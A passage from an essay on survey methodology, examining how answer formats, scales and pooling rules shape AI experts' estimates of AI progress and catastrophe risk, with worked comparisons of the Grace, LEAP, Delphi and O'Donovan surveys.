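The quantile format is therefore better for finding people who forecast well. But it confused some forecasters, who gave values in an impossible order, such as a higher value for 25% than for 50%. Part of its advantage may also come from the scoring, because the researchers had to use a different accuracy score for each format. In their simulations, the scores for probability forecasts bunched together whenever the outcome was unsurprising, which makes good forecasters harder to identify. A format can also rank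 people consistently and still produce answers that are wrong on average, so these results don't show whether 17 or 34 years is closer to the truth.

An even larger difference appeared when Grace and colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but the date for every occupation was 2116. This is odd, because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. The gap has been more than sixty years in all three surveys since 2016. By comparison, the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, a change Grace and colleagues present as one of their main findings.

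The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one word, because the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job probably leads people to give a later date. Some may also have thought that an occupation involves more than its tasks.

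Grace and colleagues also used a third method, asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance during their time in it and extrapolating at the same rate. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 years for tasks and far from the 93 for occupations. This is only a weak reason to trust the earlier date more, since progress in a single area is different from building machines that can do everything.

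Estimates of extinction look much steadier. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or a comparably bad outcome in four ways, and every median was 5% or 10%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Because people favour round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% when that share passes half. The doubling therefore exaggerates a fairly modest shift. However, all four questions asked for percentages, so we can't tell from them how the same researchers would have answered in a "1 in X" format.

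### The options on the page

The answer options listed with a question also influence answers. In the 1980s the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". In the first group, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second. The usual explanation is that people assume the middle of the list is typical and place themselves around it.

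People have some memory of how much television they watch, but they have no AI catastrophes to count, so the list of answers could matter more. Suppose someone feels only that the risk is on the low side and marks a point a quarter of the way along a line. On a linear scale from 0 to 100%, that mark means 25%. On a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10 million to 1, where each equal step multiplies the probability by ten, it means about 1 in 180,000. The midpoints of the two scales are 50% and about 1 in 3,000. The answers differ so much because small risks take up most of the logarithmic scale but very little of the linear one.

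One survey on existential risk from AI offered 33 options, from 0.0001% to 100%. A critic who had run a similar survey with an open question complained that 14 of these were below 10% and only two above 90%, which made low answers seem normal. The low options also came first, and on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%, though he doubted that the order mattered much.

He is right that the list was lopsided, with 20% as its middle option. But an evenly spaced list from 0 to 100% has 50% in the middle, which suggests that an even chance of catastrophe is the normal view. Respondents also couldn't use it to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. Any list makes some answers look typical, and measuring how much that matters requires giving a second group a different list, which this survey didn't do.

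*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes letting forecasters choose the cut-off points. A forecaster would state the death toll she considers 50%, 25%, 1% or 0.1% likely, instead of giving a probability for each of several death tolls. This resembles the quantile format, so it would probably confuse some people in the same way.

### The LEAP scenarios

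The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts about AI progress. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and offered no other choice. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes.

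In November 2025 the blogger Yarrow argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the survey's slow scenario was already very ambitious, and that using it as the minimum could push answers upwards. Yarrow later pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032.

A LEAP report author, speaking personally, replied that the question asked which scenario would match best, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose "slow". The author added that other LEAP questions cover a wider range and that more scenarios would tire respondents. Some panellists had said that the slow scenario had already happened. A grantmaker who had recommended funding the institute noted that the panel gave "slow" only 28%, which suggested that most experts didn't think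 its level of progress would be hard to reach.

Yarrow answered that a high figure for "slow" could equally have been cited as proof that experts had seen through the framing. This seems right, because asking only one version of a question can't show how its framing affects the answers, whatever AI turns out to do by 2030. The institute could test for this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth option for less progress. The report's author said that LEAP was already including tests of framing.

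The dispute also exposed a simpler mistake. The question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the report presented the answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow compared the question to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The share will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption slightly more likely than not should answer about 100%. A panellist who is instead sure that opinion will be split, with 30% choosing "rapid", should answer 30% even if she thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning a majority.

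The institute asks people to predict other people's answers because it can then pay them for accuracy without having to decide for itself which scenario came true. Karger describes an experiment supporting the general idea, which divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them questions whose answers would soon be known. People whose pay depended on predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people whose pay depended on the actual outcomes, and both groups did better than people with no such incentive. But the experiment tested how well people predict good forecasters' answers, which is different from predicting how a vote will split.

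By early December 2025, after titotal had also pressed the point, the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". One of the forecasters admitted that he had misread the question himself.

### How to ask about very small probabilities

Nobody yet has a well-tested way to ask about risks as small as 1 in a million. Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a request for ideas after the institute's tournament, that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but exaggerate it once someone asks them to think about it. Because a survey on extinction has to ask, it may inflate the answers.

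Zhang and Maloney, cited in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, found that people's estimates of how often things happen are distorted in a regular pattern, visible in the logarithm of the odds. If someone's estimated log-odds were always half the true value, they would judge a 1 in 100 chance to be about 1 in 11, and a 1 in a million chance to be about 1 in 1,000. The first estimate is about nine times too high and the second about a thousand times too high, so they would overestimate the rarest events most.

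Morris mentions an argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should be more cautious and treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. A reader replied that people mostly make the opposite mistake, saying 0.001% when they should say 0.000001%. That fits the pattern Zhang and Maloney found. But the public's answers of 1 in 30 million may have been too low, so the direction of the error probably depends on the question too.

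**Comparison with known risks.** Karger showed his interviewer, Rodriguez, how comparison with a known risk can change an estimate. She first guessed that a person in the US has less than a 1 in a million chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. When Karger told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that fatal stings are probably more common and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The comparison raised her estimate, so examples of rare events don't always lower answers. It helped because she knew something about both dangers, which is less clearly true when people compare lightning with a superintelligent AI.

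One success is weak evidence that comparisons help, and Karger says he doesn't know whether they do on average. A larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov was testing different ways of asking about unlikely events whose true probabilities are known. By September 2024 it had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Some methods were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether that difference would last.

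**Relative judgments.** A survey could ask people only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one. Morris describes plans to test this, and to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves when they compare tiny probabilities. A reader suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact figure. This doesn't require any knowledge of lightning, but it brings back the problem of which options to print.

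Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend diagrams that split an event into steps. Forecasters give the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Four steps with chances of 10%, 20%, 10% and 5% multiply to 1 in 10,000, so forecasters don't have to estimate such a small number directly. They can go wrong by ignoring how closely the steps are related, as in Nate Silver's forecast about Trump.

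Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also want forecasters to practise in simulated worlds, though they concede that a century of research has found it hard to transfer skills from one subject to another. The hour of training that helped in the Good Judgment Project was for ordinary questions that closed within months. Checking for contradictions is easier. A forecaster who gives war within three years a lower probability than war within one year has made a mistake, and an organiser can point it out without knowing the true risk.

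*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends presenting a statistic in more than one way, for example as 5% and as five out of every 100 people. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. This advice is for people who publish numbers, but surveys could use it too. When a respondent types 2%, the form could show "2 in 100, or 600,000 in 30 million" before she confirms it. If she later enters 1 in 30 million for the same event, an interviewer could show her both answers and ask which one she believes.

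## What did AI experts say when asked in different formats?

Several teams have asked large groups of experts about the dangers of AI, each in its own format, and the results can seem contradictory. In one study, the experts' average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for each of 18 risks. In another, about 3% of researchers named extinction as their biggest worry. Nobody has yet asked a panel of AI experts to give both a percentage and a "1 in X" for the same catastrophe.

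### The Delphi study's five levels

The 18 risks come from a Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

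For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm in the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective measures. The definitions covered ten kinds of harm, including these four.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
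| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
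| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

The levels are hard to compare across columns. A leak of two million people's data is "severe", and so is an accident that kills half a million people. Some thresholds are also very low for an economy-wide risk. One panellist, quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, called the question "severely flawed" because substantial harm had already happened. If AI put 200 graphic designers who each earn $50,000 a year out of work for a year, they would lose $10 million, well into the "substantial" level, even if everyone else benefited. An expert who reasoned this way could hardly put any points on the two lowest levels for unemployment. Another panellist asked whether "harm" meant the total or the difference from a world without AI.

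Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

Saeri and colleagues explain that their probabilities summarize what experts believe, that 10% is only a reference level for comparing risks, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. They had made one large change themselves, raising the threshold for a financial catastrophe from $10 billion in pilot tests to $100 billion, because some risks, such as cybercrime, were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's public summary of the study, however, says that 18 risk domains "carry" a probability of at least 10%, which makes the probability sound like a measured property of the risk.

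Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 probabilities into an overall chance of catastrophe, because they never asked about the joint probability and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The categories also overlap. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the deaths could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

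### Which risks come out worst?

A ranking of the risks depends on how the researchers summarize the points. *Severity × Likelihood*, MIT FutureTech's interactive chart of the results, calculates mean severity by numbering the five levels from 1 to 5 and averaging them, weighted by their probabilities.

Saeri and colleagues use this mean to choose their five most severe risks.

| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
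|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

False information and dangerous capabilities have almost the same mean severity, although the probability of catastrophe is 8.7 percentage points lower for false information. The means are close only because experts gave false information more points on the middle severity levels and fewer at the bottom of the scale.

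How much this matters depends on how far apart the severity levels are. If all the harm were financial and each outcome caused the lowest loss in its category, a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a severe outcome $100 million. The expected loss would then be about $21.5 billion for dangerous capabilities, about two thirds more than the $12.8 billion for false information, although the mean severities differ by less than 2%. Severe outcomes add little to either total. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because different experts rated the two risks and the 95% confidence intervals for catastrophe (16.9–26.4% and 8.9–18.1%) overlap slightly.

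False information would not make the top five if the ranking used the probability of catastrophe. That probability was about 17% for AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones and about 14% for failures of governance. The headline of Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) fits a ranking by catastrophe, but the paper's own list of five ranks risks by mean severity, so a reader could easily confuse the two.

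Experts ranked the risks differently when choosing their "top three concerns". Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities, which topped the severity table, tied for fourth. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them, so even the top choice was only about twice as popular as expected by chance.

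Overreliance on AI moved furthest in the other direction, from twentieth for severity to eighth for concern. Besides the difference in who answered, Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may care about things the severity definitions don't fully capture. That seems plausible for overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and weaker social ties, because none of the ten kinds of harm obviously covers loneliness.

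### Do people drift towards equal shares?

Having to divide 100 points among five levels may itself have influenced the answers. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among the categories a question offers, a bias they called partition dependence. They suggest that people start by treating every category as equally likely and then don't adjust enough for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

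With five levels, an equal split gives 20% to catastrophe. A simple way to write the idea is

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × 20%

where w is the weight that the equal split keeps, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the expert ignores her own belief).

| Expert's belief about catastrophe | Answer if w = 0.25 | Answer if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 25% |

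Experts who thought all 24 catastrophes impossible would still give each of them 10% if w were 0.5, and 5% if w were 0.25. In the study, no risk fell below 5%, even with pragmatic mitigations. Partition dependence could therefore produce results like the study's most widely reported ones.

This is only a hypothesis, and some of the evidence counts against a strong version of it. The averages for dangerous capabilities and for weapons are above 20%, and a pull towards 20% can't raise an average above 20%. The experts also distinguished between scenarios, more than halving the probability for competitive dynamics when they assumed mitigations. One expert on discrimination put 70 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and none on "catastrophic", which is far from an equal split.

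In the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, every respondent divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also answered one of three direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. 38% of respondents gave the worst of the five options at least 10%, compared with 41–51% for the direct questions. If the researchers had been strongly drawn toward an equal split, the worst option should have received more than the direct questions did. But the events were not identical, and extinction may be so obviously extreme that people don't start from an equal share. That may be less true of "catastrophic" in the Delphi study, which covers a much less familiar mixture of outcomes.

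A proper test would randomly assign experts to different versions of the question, keeping the definition of a catastrophe the same.

| Version of the question | Share for catastrophe under an equal split |
|---|---|
| The five original levels | 20% |
| Four levels, with "negligible" and "minor" merged | 25% |
| Seven levels, with "catastrophic" divided into three | 43% |
| Two options, catastrophe or no catastrophe | 50% |

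If the format has no effect, the total for catastrophe should be the same in every version. If the total rises with the equal share, the size of the rise would give an estimate of w. The test should include both risks that experts know well and risks that nobody knows much about, because Fox and Clemen's results suggest that judgments of the little-known ones would be more biased.

### A smaller disaster with a lower probability

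The LEAP panel's forecasts seem to contradict the Delphi study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

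Both experts and superforecasters also gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. The institute's wording suggests that this figure, like the 50% it reports for 2035, assumes that the event happens at some point before 2051. If so, the experts' overall probability for 2031 is about 0.25 × 0.62, or 15%. (Multiplying two medians gives only a rough figure. If the one-in-four chance didn't depend on that assumption, the answer would simply be 25%.)

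Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths, compared with 50 for LEAP's event. Any event that kills a million people also meets the lower threshold, so a panel that agreed with the Delphi experts would have to give LEAP's event at least a 21.5% chance. LEAP's forecast was lower, but the studies differ in ways that could explain much of the gap.

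| | Delphi study | LEAP question |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Over 1 million | At least 50 |
| Financial threshold | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Other harms that count | Eight more kinds, including loss of democracy and privacy | None |
| What happens | Harm from a category of risk over five years | An AI-driven event |
| Assumption about policy | No additional measures against AI risks | None reported |
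| Summary of the answers | Mean | Median |
| Format | 100 points over five levels | Probability of one outcome |

Under the Delphi study's definition of catastrophe, an expert who expects AI to help create a total surveillance state could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die. LEAP has separate questions about politics. Its median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of eight large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. That outcome would fall short of the global collapse that the Delphi study calls catastrophic, but the estimate shows that experts can take political harms seriously without including them in a forecast of deaths.

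The financial thresholds are equal but may cover different losses. According to the institute, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 even with slow AI progress. If losses stayed at $25 billion a year, they would reach $125 billion in five years without any single event coming close to $100 billion. A Delphi expert could add up those losses and call them catastrophic if she attributed enough of them to AI, while a LEAP forecaster would count only a single huge attack.

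LEAP forecasters could allow for the chance that governments and companies will respond to the danger. In the business-as-usual scenario, Delphi experts had to assume that governments and companies would take no further action. When the experts assumed pragmatic mitigations instead, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, which is already below 15%.

A few very worried people can raise the mean far above the median. If seven experts say 2% and three say 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is 19.4%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a similar gap is likely in their Delphi study. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9% and the median was 5%. If the same ratio applied to the Delphi study, its mean of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would correspond to a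 median of about 12%. The actual ratio might be quite different, but the study's data are public, so anyone can calculate the medians.

Partition dependence could raise the Delphi figures for risks that experts privately consider far less than 20% likely. The Delphi experts were also AI risk specialists rating their own areas, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be especially concerned. But LEAP's superforecasters were at least as worried about this event as its experts, so a lack of forecasting experience doesn't seem enough to explain the difference.

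The definitions probably matter most, because they change which event the experts are judging. To test this, researchers could ask both panels the same question about deaths alone, with the same deadline and assumptions, and summarize the answers in the same way. Any remaining gap would have to come from the answer format or from differences between the people on the two panels.

Saeri and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard that would treat 2% and 20% as consistent. They also note that forecasts in earlier tournaments put the probability of a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%. LEAP's ninth survey used a similar threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and tied its forecasts to scenarios for the pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario,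 AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute's headline gives a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but understates the relative change by 2030. The absolute increase is smallest by 2030, at less than one percentage point, and reaches eight points by 2100. The word "catastrophe" can also cover very different outcomes, so an expert could, without contradiction, give 20% to the Delphi study's version by 2030 and 0.08% to this one.

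### One group of researchers, several impressions

When two studies get different answers, the cause could be the question format or the people surveyed. Grace and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking one pool of AI researchers many kinds of questions. Their survey results appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers answered in October 2023, so their answers don't reflect the three years of rapid progress since then.

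AI researchers' median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, which could be cited as evidence that they are worried. Respondents also read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of those asked, 54% said this was a "very important" problem or one of the most important in the field. Seventy percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI.

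The same survey could also be used to show that researchers are relaxed. In it, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Most did not think working on Russell's problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 55% believed that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

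These answers are compatible. Nearly half (48%) of the people who expected a good outcome on balance still gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance. A researcher can consider extinction unlikely, think a 5% chance of it deserves far more attention, and believe that most public fears about AI are confused. A survey that covered only her optimism or only her probability estimate would miss part of her view.

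The ratings of concern may also surprise a reader of the extinction figures. Of the eleven scenarios, the spread of false information ranked first for "extreme" concern, while a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set right ranked only seventh. Such ratings, however, mix how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be.

**Words and numbers for an intelligence explosion.** One of the survey's sharpest contrasts is between two questions about AI accelerating technological progress. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. They then chose a phrase for how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, and the median answer was "even chance (41–60%)". Respondents to a separate question gave a median probability of 20% that progress would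 be dramatically faster within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 80% that it would be within thirty years.

A journalist could report either "an even chance" or "one in five", but the difference isn't necessarily due to using words instead of numbers. The argument is that feedback *could* cause an explosion, so people can agree with it and still expect shortages of equipment or regulation to prevent one. It also allows up to five years, so someone who expects the acceleration to take four years could consistently give both answers. To isolate the effect of format, the survey would have to ask everyone about a tenfold acceleration within five years, and randomly assign half of them to choose a phrase and half to enter a percentage.

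Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports two researchers' objections to the survey's extinction questions. Thomas Dietterich points out that not everyone in the field accepts that AI able to do every possible task will eventually exist, and he thinks almost any answer could be used to support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, says the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

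AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply from the organization behind the survey, says that four versions of the question got similar answers. This answers Dietterich fairly well. The five-option question asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, but the direct questions asked only about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", and the answers to them were no lower. One version also partly answers van Erven's objection by specifying that humans would be unable to control the AI. That should make the event less likely, because it excludes extinction by other routes, such as deliberate misuse. Yet 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those who got the more general version. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that a more specific question would have lowered people's estimates.

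The similarity shows that these results don't depend on one unlucky phrase, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

### Agreeing with a worry and naming one

Many surveys ask whether people agree with a statement instead of asking for a probability. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 78% agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues cite, only 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

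The two groups may not differ as much as these figures suggest. Someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 2% could easily agree that researchers should be concerned about it, and might or might not call it "plausible". The 78% and the 36% are shares of people who agreed with a statement, so neither measures how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. Agreement items are more useful for finding out what people think should be done, since that isn't a question of probability.

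An open question lets people answer in their own words instead of responding to a prepared statement. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers around the world, conducted between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The University College London team invited 99,516 people who had posted papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to as many as three categories.

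| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues offer the low figure for existential risk as a reason to focus less on long-term, speculative dangers. They criticise the survey by Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and argue that asking for probabilities reveals little about how varied and uncertain the researchers' views are.

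An open question shows which problems occupy researchers better than a request for a percentage does. It doesn't prompt them to think about extinction, and it lets them raise worries that no survey designer would have included in a list of possible catastrophes. Some of these worries were about hype or the public misunderstanding AI.

The 3.4% is the share of researchers who named extinction as their main worry, and the 5% is a median estimate of its probability, so the two figures don't contradict each other. If every researcher gave extinction a 5% probability, all of them might still name misinformation as their main worry because they expect it sooner, or all might name extinction because it would be so much worse. The question allows only one main worry, so it can't show how many researchers would have put extinction second.

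The share also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted "existential risk" separately from "alignment and control", "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" fears (1.6%) and human "disempowerment" (1.0%). These five categories total 12.0%, more than any single category in the table. That total probably overstates concern about extinction, because an answer could fall into several categories and a worry about alignment may only be about a biased decision. Merging other categories would change the ranking again, since O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Even when a survey offers no answer options, the people who sort the answers must decide how finely to divide each topic, and that decision helps determine which worry ranks first.

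## How should many answers be combined?

To combine probabilities, an analyst has to pick a pooling rule, the formula that turns many probabilities into one. This choice affects the result, as does the choice of how to sort written answers. For example, an analyst might have to combine five experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe: 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Result if the lowest answer is exactly 0% |
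|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Median | The middle answer | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Pooled odds = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p/(1 − p) | 4.0% | 0% |

The mean is 76.1 divided by 5. The third rule uses the answers as odds, which are 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. The product of the second numbers is 7,516,476, and its fifth root is 23.7. The pooled odds are therefore 1 to 23.7, a probability of 1/24.7, or 4.0%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so researchers also call this the log-odds mean.

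An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero even if the other four experts all say 99%. Similarly, an answer of 100% makes the combined result 100%. If both appear, the formula is undefined, and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining AI forecasts, uses 50% instead.

Analysts can avoid this by replacing extreme answers with a less extreme limit, but the choice of limit has a large effect on the result. If the lowest expert says 0%, a limit of 1% gives a pooled probability of 6.3%, a limit of 0.1% gives 4.0%, and a limit of 0.01% gives 2.6%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, met this problem when he re-analysed the 2023 survey by Grace and her co-authors, because many researchers' forecasts were indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in nearly every year he looked at. He found that the arithmetic mean gave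 roughly the same results as the log-odds mean did once every forecast was limited to between 10% and 90%. He considers those limits extreme, since the survey itself asked for dates at those two probabilities.

### Which rule is right?

How to combine the answers depends on why the experts disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each rule gives exactly the correct probability. The arithmetic mean does so when the answers describe different possible cases and only one of them applies. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the chance is 55%. Similarly, someone who thinks that one of the five experts understands AI correctly, but has no idea which, should use the mean of their answers, 15.2%.

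The mean forecast's Brier score is also never worse than the average of the individual forecasts' scores, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out. If the catastrophe happens, the five experts' average score is 0.754 and the mean's is 0.719. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.059 and 0.023. The log-odds mean has no such guarantee, and would score 0.921 if the catastrophe happened.

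High answers dominate the mean. The expert who said 50% supplies two thirds of the total, while the mean barely changes whether the lowest expert says 0.1% or one in a billion. The mean can therefore discard good evidence. In an example from Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives 0.04% to the bed they checked and 49.98% to each of the others. The mean gives the third bed only 49.98%, but the log-odds mean gives it about 95%.

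Neyman argues that log-odds are a natural unit because they measure the strength of evidence. If several people start from the same probability, each person's final log-odds are the starting value plus the weight of what they learned. The log-odds mean is then the view of an imaginary expert whose evidence has average strength. The log-odds mean is also the same whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. If a discovery doubles all five experts' odds, their log-odds mean rises to 7.8% either way. The arithmetic mean becomes 22.3% if the experts update first and 26.4% if the analyst pools first.

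But as Adamczewski warns, the log-odds mean is a good choice only if the extreme answers can be taken at face value. Very small answers about AI can depend heavily on the question's format. If the expert who gave the lowest answer had instead written "1 in 30 million" in the "1 in X" format, the mean and median would have stayed the same, but the log-odds mean would have fallen from 4.0% to 0.5%.

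The median protects against both kinds of outlier. This matters a great deal for dates, which have no upper limit. Researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. Their median answer was 70, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few people wrote enormous numbers. The median also gives the same combined forecast whether an analyst pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. Adamczewski chose it for that reason, though he had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement on the mean.

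A drawback of the median is that most of the answers hardly affect it. The two experts with the highest estimates could both move to 99% and the median would still be 5%. Medians also need not add up to 100%. If three experts each give 90% to a different one of three severity levels and 5% to each of the others, the three medians add up to only 15%.

For many everyday questions, the choice between the two means makes little difference. With answers of 30% and 80%, the arithmetic mean is 55% and the log-odds mean is 57%. In simulations by Tammet and colleagues where the arithmetic mean was exactly right, the log-odds mean was only slightly less accurate. But when the answers are small probabilities that differ by factors of ten or a hundred, as AI experts' answers do, one mean can be almost four times the other. Much of the disagreement about AI seems to come from different views of how the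 technology will develop, not from separate pieces of evidence, which favours the arithmetic mean for making decisions. Seeing all five answers would still help a reader more than seeing a single mean.

### Pushing the answer away from 50%

None of the three rules can give a result above the highest answer or below the lowest, but the correct result sometimes lies outside that range. Neyman imagines a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each gives a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip. The right combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because they have then seen two heads between them.

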